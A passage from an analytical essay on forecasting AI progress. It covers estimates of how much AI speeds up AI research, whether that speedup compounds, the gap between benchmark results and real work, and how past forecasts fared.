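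The numbers in the first step come from the earlier example, in which training computation and algorithms each added half an order of magnitude a year, for a total of one. If the total doubles to two and computation still adds half, algorithms must add one and a half, three times as much as before.

For the second step, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, research output = labor^s × computation^(1 − s), with s = 0.5. Making algorithmic progress m times as fast then requires m^(1/s) times as much labor. The table applies this to several overall speedups and values of s.

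| Overall speedup due to AI | Speedup in algorithms | Labor needed, s = 0.55 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | 25 | 214 |

The row for 1.7 corresponds to Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the part of the speedup due to AI. Even if labor and computation matter equally, the required increase in labor runs from about 2.6 to 25 within the range that would not have surprised METR, so "about ten" is a rough central value. It also assumes that Anthropic's human workforce kept growing at its old rate. If hiring sped up, less of the increase has to come from AI.

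In July, Kwa calculated that doubling the pace of research would take only a 3.5-fold increase in labor. His exponent for labor, 0.55, is close to Cotra's. Their estimates differ mostly because he applied the doubling directly to research output, while Cotra applied it to all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

The tenfold increase in Cotra's calculation means that AI helps as much as if every researcher could think, read, talk and write ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the same quantity as a choice that a company would be equally happy to make either way. With a fourfold increase, the company could keep AI, or give it up and have its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour. Having ten times as many staff would help less than having staff who work ten times as fast,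 because people have to coordinate and some work must happen in sequence.

Cotra notes that her figure fits with informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. This is weak support, because people who overestimated the effect in March may have done so again in October. The median answer in an Anthropic survey in March was already four, and Redwood Research considered a true fourfold increase very unlikely.

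The increase in research output can also be estimated from code output. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI did not help with the rest, Kwa's model gives a 2.8-fold (8^0.5) increase in research output. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. A rise from 2.5 to 10 within half a year would be remarkable, so 10 may be too high. It is still possible, because Kwa counted only help with coding and Anthropic's internal models improved over the summer.

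Cotra then considers what happens if the process compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further and helping them build even better AI sooner. She concludes that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year."

### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that METR's findings point to an earlier date for full automation of AI research. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates this from the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. AI could take over all the research at a company within a year and then improve at a high but steady pace.

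Whether it accelerates depends on a loop with three stages, and Davidson considers what METR's findings imply about each:

- **More capable AI supplies more research labor.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, since about two years' worth of earlier progress on the index came with a very large increase in labor.
- **More labor produces more total research effort.** He strengthened this link only slightly, because experiments also need computation.
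- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** He strengthened this a bit, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve.

A researcher may program an idea in an afternoon and still have to wait weeks for a training run. In the first version of his post, Davidson wrote that METR's findings ruled out the strong view of this bottleneck, that extra labor barely helps unless computation speeds up too. Six days later he wrote only that they count against it. The more cautious wording is better, because the argument depends on METR's guess about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

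If that guess is right, the table above counts against the strong view. With s = 0.3, a 1.7-fold speedup requires a 19-fold increase in labor, which is more than even Anthropic's staff report. A bottleneck could also appear later. Davidson finds it plausible that computation will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

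Ideas may also become harder to find faster than AI can supply the labor to find them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He also argued, partly from OpenAI data, that progress was not running away. METR's later findings are evidence against any claim that progress has not sped up, but they do not refute his main argument, because a weak loop can produce a speedup that fades.

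Suppose a tenfold gain in effective compute gives a company ten times as much research labor. If labor and computation matter equally and experimental computation stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find. The pace of algorithmic progress doubles if the next improvement is 1.6 times as hard to find, stays the same if it is 3.2 times as hard, and halves if it is 6.3 times as hard.

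A stronger computation bottleneck has a similar effect. With s = 0.2, the same tenfold increase in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, so the acceleration would stop if ideas became 1.6 times as hard to find.

The table again uses the gap of four orders of magnitude, which took 48 months to close at the old pace. Training computation still adds half an order of magnitude a year. The pace of algorithmic progress changes after each order of magnitude, but in the "fades" column it never falls below its old rate, because ordinary growth in staff and computation continues.

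| Current speedup | Fades: pace halves each time | Holds: pace stays the same | Compounds: pace doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 45 months | 37 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 40 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 34 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The estimated date depends most on the assumption about feedback. At a current speedup of 2, the wait is 12 months if the speedup compounds and 40 months if the pace fades. If the pace holds, varying the speedup across METR's whole range changes the wait less, from 37 months to 16. The size of the gap matters less if the speedup compounds, because a fifth order of magnitude then adds about two weeks, compared with six months if the pace holds and a year if it fades.

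The choice of four orders of magnitude is arbitrary, but the example shows how much of the one-year forecast comes from compounding. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Davidson also reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Davidson thinks that "it could still go either way." In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

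If METR's central estimate is right and the speedup lasts, the wait in the example is half what it was at the old pace, even without compounding. The evidence for this shorter wait is considerably better than the evidence for an intelligence explosion, because it requires only that a measured change continue. With a current speedup of 2, the second order of magnitude would take 3.4 months if progress compounds, 6 months if the speedup stays at 2 and almost 10 months if it fades. METR's estimate of the current pace is too uncertain to distinguish these cases today, but another assessment in late 2027, with the same index and fewer redactions, probably could.

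## Converting a benchmark result into real work

Most of the trends so far come from tests, but forecasts are usually about real work. On METR's tests, the best AI agents succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about a week. When OpenAI's researchers gave agents some of their work in October 2026, the agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unless someone helped them. A forecaster who wants a date for automated work needs a way to convert test results into estimates of performance on real work.

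### What a test leaves out

A good benchmark task has a clear goal, includes everything needed to reach it, and ends in a result that a computer can check. Ordinary work often lacks all three. Suppose a manager asks a programmer to make an online shop's checkout page faster. The programmer has to find out how much faster, and whether she can drop a rarely used feature. She may remember from a meeting last year that another team relies on the old code. Her new version may pass every test and still be hard for colleagues to maintain, and it may take weeks to learn whether sales went up. In a benchmark version, the goal would be to reduce one specified number, which a computer would then measure.

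METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and has no automatic score. In its original study of time horizons, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Slow feedback also makes it harder to train models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found the speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark and could easily have missed one.

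If AI performs worse on real work than on benchmarks but improves equally fast on both, a forecaster only needs to add a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast. If AI also improves more slowly on real work, the delay keeps growing. The two cases lead to very different dates, so it matters which one the data support.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents. The first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September, and OpenAI published the second under the same main title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the second report's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

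| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By a naive linear extrapolation, agents would reach 80% on the shorter tasks in another 10 months, whether progress is measured in percentage points or in logits. The longer tasks would take 14 months in percentage points and 11 in logits. Agents would therefore reach 80% on both between late summer and the end of 2027.

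The kind of task affects agents' success rate more than seven months of progress does. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. That difference is 2.4 logits, equivalent to 13 to 16 months of progress at the rates in the table.

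For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have taken, since nobody had timed people doing them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could bias the result either way, because a researcher may abandon a failed attempt or use a good result without commenting on it. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports can't be treated as one series.

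The success rate also depends on whether it counts only unaided work. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting every success would more than double the rate for tasks of that length. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still save a researcher hours, but it can't replace the researcher.

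OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, all of the same length. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, it succeeds half the time. If they come to trust it and make four-fifths of the tasks hard, its success rate falls to 32%, though its ability has not changed. Researchers could also learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them, which would raise the rate. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time, so the table may understate the improvement.

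### A 33-fold gap

Naam used these data to argue that benchmark trends badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to predict the time horizons METR would measure at 80% success. He then compared these predictions with the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Google published its figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The table shows how many times longer each predicted horizon is than the companies' own figures.

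| Source of the forecast horizon | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI scores of the best models on September 1, 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The first row is the best estimate of the difference between tests and work, because it compares the same models on both. The last row also includes any lead the best models had over those the companies' researchers were using. It starts from a forecast horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

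The twelve-minute figure and the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can both be correct if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. To check, we can draw METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
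| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. He also found that it grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, which matches the second row. But the first row, which comes from the same four numbers, shows performance on real work improving almost as fast as performance on METR's tests.

The 50% result is more reliable than the 80% result because it lies close to the measured tasks. The 80% horizon depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If agents had succeeded on 36% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes and would not have grown since March. At 34%, it would be 20 minutes and would have doubled in less than a year. Success rates on tasks under an hour would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

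The gap is also smaller at 50% success, where METR's horizon of about 40 hours for recent models is 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's data.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam's essay ends with responses to three objections: the ECI may be the wrong index for this purpose, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. We can estimate how much each objection would change the ratio if it were correct.

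Errors in the ECI scores are unlikely to explain much. One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 points, so a 33-fold error would require the scores to be off by about 25 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The conversion from scores into hours is a more serious concern. For GPT-6 Astra, which was new in September, the section on task length estimates an 80% horizon of 2.9 to 7.3 hours, based on METR's approximate 50% horizon. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models of that month, roughly four to nine times as long. Using the shorter horizons would cut the 133-fold ratio to between 14 and 36. If the conversion overstated the other models' horizons by as much, the 33-fold ratio would fall to between 4 and 9.

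Anthropic would need a lead of about a year and a half to close the gap, even if task length doubles every 3.6 months. Its Fable 5.2 scored 5 points above Astra on the index, which is worth one doubling and would leave a 16-fold gap. Anthropic may have much better models that it has not released, and METR saw evidence about them that the public can't see, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI does, which would be the simplest way to settle this objection.

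The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it first seems. A researcher may ask for something that no one could do, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for different shares of impossible tasks, with success measured only on the possible ones.

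| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be 2.7 times as long, which would cut a 33-fold gap to about 12. The trend would change even more. The horizon at 80% success, which appears to be barely growing, would be doubling every six months, because a fixed share of impossible tasks holds down a high success rate much more than a low one. The share may well be lower than 20%. For tasks that involve monitoring training runs, it can't be above 21%, since agents succeeded on 79% of them.

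Some of the remaining gap could come from errors in human completion times, since OpenAI's times are also estimates. A 2.3-fold error, the size ErnestScribbler considered, and a 20% share of impossible tasks would together cut the gap from 33-fold to about 5-fold. If Naam's conversion also overstates horizons fourfold, almost none of the gap would remain. But that would require every error to exaggerate the gap, and METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks is a good reason to think much of it is real.

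### A fixed delay or a slower trend

If the gap stays the same, a forecaster can convert it into a delay by multiplying the number of doublings it contains by the doubling time, d.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay if d is 3.6 months | Delay if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133-fold | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 177-fold | 7.5 | 27 months | 52 months |

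At the fast rate, AI makes up a 33-fold difference in a year and a half, so a ratio of 33 doesn't refute the benchmark forecasts. GPT-5's result allows a rough check of that delay. In August 2025 its 80% horizon on METR's tests was 25 minutes, so the best models had probably passed 12 minutes around the beginning of that year. OpenAI's agents reached about the same length on real work by the autumn of 2026, 18 to 21 months later.

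If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the horizon on tests, any fixed delay between the two will eventually be too short. Suppose the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every seven. The gap between them then doubles every 7.4 months, so it grows from 33-fold to about 100-fold in a year and to about 310-fold in two.

The earlier estimate for month-long tasks (167 hours) shows what is at stake. Starting from an 80% horizon of 7.3 hours, AI would reach them on METR's tests in 16 months at the fast rate. A real-work horizon 33 times shorter starts at 13 minutes:

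| Doubling time on real work | Wait for month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.9 years |
| 7 months | 5.6 years |
| 19 months | 15 years |

The size of the gap matters less than the doubling time. Halving the gap removes one doubling, which shortens the wait by 3.6 months in the first row and by 19 months in the last. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating the real-work trend than into deciding whether the gap is 33-fold or 15-fold.

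The available evidence slightly favors a delay over a much slower trend. Todd points out that in METR's original study the messier tasks improved at a similar rate to the others, though none of those tasks was as messy as novel research. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. However, Naam found slow growth at 80% success, which matters more than 50% for many jobs. That finding rests on four months of data, which is too little to establish a trend.

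### Tasks that need judgment

Research also includes work that has no obviously correct result. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that test judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

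These results show that AI is behind on judgment, but not how fast it is catching up.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. His best example is a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which compares the scores models give each argument with the scores experts give. If progress continues at its pace since 2023, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028.

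That date fits well with a fixed delay of 18 to 35 months. But agreeing with experts about an argument's quality is easier to measure than producing a good argument, and METR's result on designing evaluations suggests that it may also be easier to do.

Todd also cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. At that rate, about two percentage points a month, reaching 80% would take another 32 months. It could happen much sooner, since scores often rise faster once they are above zero.

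Some of his other evidence is about sales. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books with a substantial share of AI-generated text account for about 10% of book revenue. People are clearly finding uses for AI in these fields, but higher spending may reflect lower prices or wider access as well as better work.

A more basic difficulty is that every benchmark needs a scoring method. One test of research taste, for example, asks models to design experiments for improving an AI system, and gives higher scores to models that get the same result with less computation. Models began improving faster on it around the start of 2026. But the test gives the model its goal, and much of a senior researcher's judgment goes into choosing goals. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. Researchers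 may have kept that work because agents were bad at it, or because they had not yet tried delegating it.

Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. He still expects them to improve quickly, because the usual training methods work even when feedback is slow, and what models learn on tasks with checkable answers partly carries over to these skills. If he is right, these skills add a longer delay to the forecast, but if the carryover is weak, they could hold back full automation for much longer, even if AI does everything else.

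### Measuring the help that people get

Another way to convert benchmark progress into real work is to measure how much the models speed people up. An AI can help a company get more work done even if it cannot finish a job alone.

Measuring how much AI helps with real work has become difficult. An earlier METR trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. METR started a larger trial that August, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, their absence makes the measured benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't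 accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

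The design has clear advantages over OpenAI's internal figures. Everyone did the same task, so the result doesn't depend on what people chose to delegate, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers all got the better model. But the 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times as fast.

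The task also had a result that a computer can measure, the running time of a program. If such work takes up half of a researcher's day and the newer model doesn't help with the other half, the day's work goes only 1.3 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8)). To forecast research output, METR would need to repeat the experiment on work such as choosing a project or interpreting a confusing result. Repeating the same task with each new model would also produce a trend in human hours saved, which is closer to what employers care about than a test score.

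Another approach is to ask researchers how much they value the agents. OpenAI's November report surveyed researchers about a hypothetical trade, and the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If a team with 60% of its staff and the agents is as good as a full team without them, the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in staff. That is far below the tenfold increase in labor that Cotra inferred for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, and the two estimates answer different questions, but the gap is another reason to treat her figure as uncertain.

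### Two measures of paid work

Benchmarks can also use work that someone would pay for, but the remaining gap still depends on the choice of test. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on about 48% of the tasks.

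A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

These launch results are old, but they date from nearly the same time, so progress between them can't explain the difference. On a logit scale, the distance to 80% was 1.5 on GDPval and 5.0 on the Remote Labor Index. Assuming the same rate of improvement on both, a forecaster using the Remote Labor Index would have expected reaching 80% to take more than three times as long.

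The two tests sample different parts of paid work. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and the necessary files, and most require a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects are often much longer and require products such as videos, 3D models or playable games. To complete them, an agent has to use several kinds of software and check the result by looking at or listening to it. One corrupted file can make a whole project worthless, whereas a report with a weak paragraph may still be better than the expert's.

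The two benchmarks also have different standards. GDPval compares the AI's work with a human expert's and counts ties in the AI's favor, so the AI can gain a point because the expert made a mistake. It doesn't count the time an employer would spend checking the work, or the damage from a rare but serious mistake. The Remote Labor Index gives credit only if the finished project is good enough to deliver, so an AI that does nine-tenths of a project gets none.

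GDPval is the closer match for a forecast about office work in which a person reviews every draft, while the Remote Labor Index is better for forecasting when a client could hire an AI instead of a freelancer. The Remote Labor Index score will probably stay low for longer than GDPval's and then rise quickly.

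## Checking the method against past forecasts and reporting the spread

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until its date arrives, but a forecaster can check whether the same method would have predicted recent progress and see how other people's short-term forecasts turned out. There is little evidence of this kind, and much of it comes from 2025 and 2026. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's weaknesses.

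### Hiding the recent results

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the forecast with what happened next:

1. Pick a cutoff date and remove every result published after it. This includes later corrections to older results, such as METR's change to GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, because a forecaster at the time would not have had them.
2. Fix the scale, the period and the curve, then fit the remaining data.
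3. Forecast the hidden results, with a range for each.
4. Record the size of the errors and how many results fell inside their ranges.
5. Repeat with other cutoff dates and other measures, including some on which AI has improved slowly.

FrontierMath shows why forecasters have to make the choices in step 2 before they look at the hidden results. In late 2024 the best score was 2%, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. A year later it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table shows the scores a forecaster would have predicted for September 2026 by extending that year's progress by nine months.

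| Scale | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 70% | 53% |
| Logit | 91% | 55% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 59% | 51% |

The actual score was 94%, so one of the six forecasts came close. It used the logit, which has the best theoretical support of the three scales, so its success was not just luck. But the logit came close only with the 2% starting score, and a forecaster could have defended either starting score. Anyone who chooses that combination now is fitting the method to a known result, and needs a different benchmark or a later date to test it.

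### What two good years show

A successful two-year forecast supports a ten-year one less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster thinks a trend's yearly chance of breaking is either 5% or 30%, with both equally likely. The trend then has a 31% chance of lasting ten years. If it holds for two years, the 5% figure becomes more plausible, but the chance of the trend lasting another ten years rises only to 40%.

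The data also allow few long tests. METR's time horizons go back to 2019. If fitting the first line takes two years of data, the rest of the series is long enough for two separate two-year tests but only one five-year test. Moving the cutoff one month at a time produces many more tests, but they mostly reuse the same results.

A trend can also continue while the meaning of its measure changes. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra argues that software projects become easier to divide as they get longer. Debugging one failing test is a single hour-long task, but most projects that take many months resemble a bundle of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. We can't use a backtest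 on tasks of up to 20 hours to check whether she is right.

### Forecasts for 2026

In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts with what had happened. The table shows some of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Quantity | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
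| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

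Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still didn't expect a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. In logits, these rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20.

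In January 2026, Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

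In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours reached the upper end of her January range, with more than three months of the year left. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would reach nearly 80 hours by the end of December. That would make her first forecast much too low and her second a little too high, although METR has since changed its tasks.

Cotra also made ten yes-or-no forecasts for 2026, five that she considered about 80% likely to come true and five about 20% likely. She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly achieved two of the milestones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, but it was nowhere near able to organize a wedding. It had proved new theorems, though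 it was unclear whether it could write the paper for a top journal unaided.

She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show that, because her probabilities add up to five expected successes by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, and AI had two clear successes and two arguable ones. Mathematics provides stronger evidence, since AI was far ahead of her forecasts there, though it was roughly on schedule in logistics.

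### When the expected jump did not come

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought progress might be very fast because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He considered a 50% time horizon of eight hours plausible by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

In response, he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He also forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a time horizon of about 12 hours in September 2026, less than a third of the reported 40 hours.

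In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reversed course and raised his probability for the end of 2028, the same deadline as before, to just under 30%. Several models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen agents complete software projects that would take people months.

It was sensible for him to lower his probability when the expected jump didn't happen, though one reader asked at the time whether he was reading too much into a single release. His probability fell by almost half and then nearly doubled because of only a few model releases. Such a figure is likely to move that much again.

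*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on its quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computation. The 80% time horizon was on schedule when compared with a central run of their model, but a third behind when compared with the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

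Their worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up.

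The pace was only 17% for the speedup that AI gives to AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Both figures rest on uncertain estimates of the speedup, but the change shows that one grading may be a poor predictor of the next.

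An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), assessed all 53 of the scenario's predictions in April. It listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. The scenario therefore scores 51% if all the predictions are counted, or 87% if those 22 are excluded.

### Six years of surveys

Surveys of AI researchers offer a longer record. In the 2016 round, respondents also estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events about seven years later and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result, on the video game Angry Birds, was outside the researchers' 90% range.

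The survey's organizers repeated the questions in 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none arrived late. Some had already happened before the survey, such as an AI beating top poker players in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

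Alexander suggests that people tend to pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If respondents had always given the same number of years, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between that and no change in the date. An answer like "in about six years" looked very accurate when given in 2016 but badly wrong when given in 2022. If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey's success owed a lot to timing.

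Planned Obsolescence reported that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, but later surveys still underestimated progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI model's proposed solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

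### Whether trends beat judgment

Survey respondents forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 reasonably well. The table compares the median forecasts with the results, using figures from Epoch AI and, for SWE-bench Verified, from Lifland and Kokotajlo. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
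| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% | +7 | +0.54 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −0.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | −20 | −1.03 |

The choice of scale also affects how the forecasts are graded. In percentage points, the error on OSWorld is almost twice the error on SWE-bench Verified, but in logits the two errors are about the same size.

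The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but a single accurate forecast may be luck, and this benchmark was new and had hardly any trend to extend. Todd gave a lower number despite forecasting months later and for a date a year further ahead.

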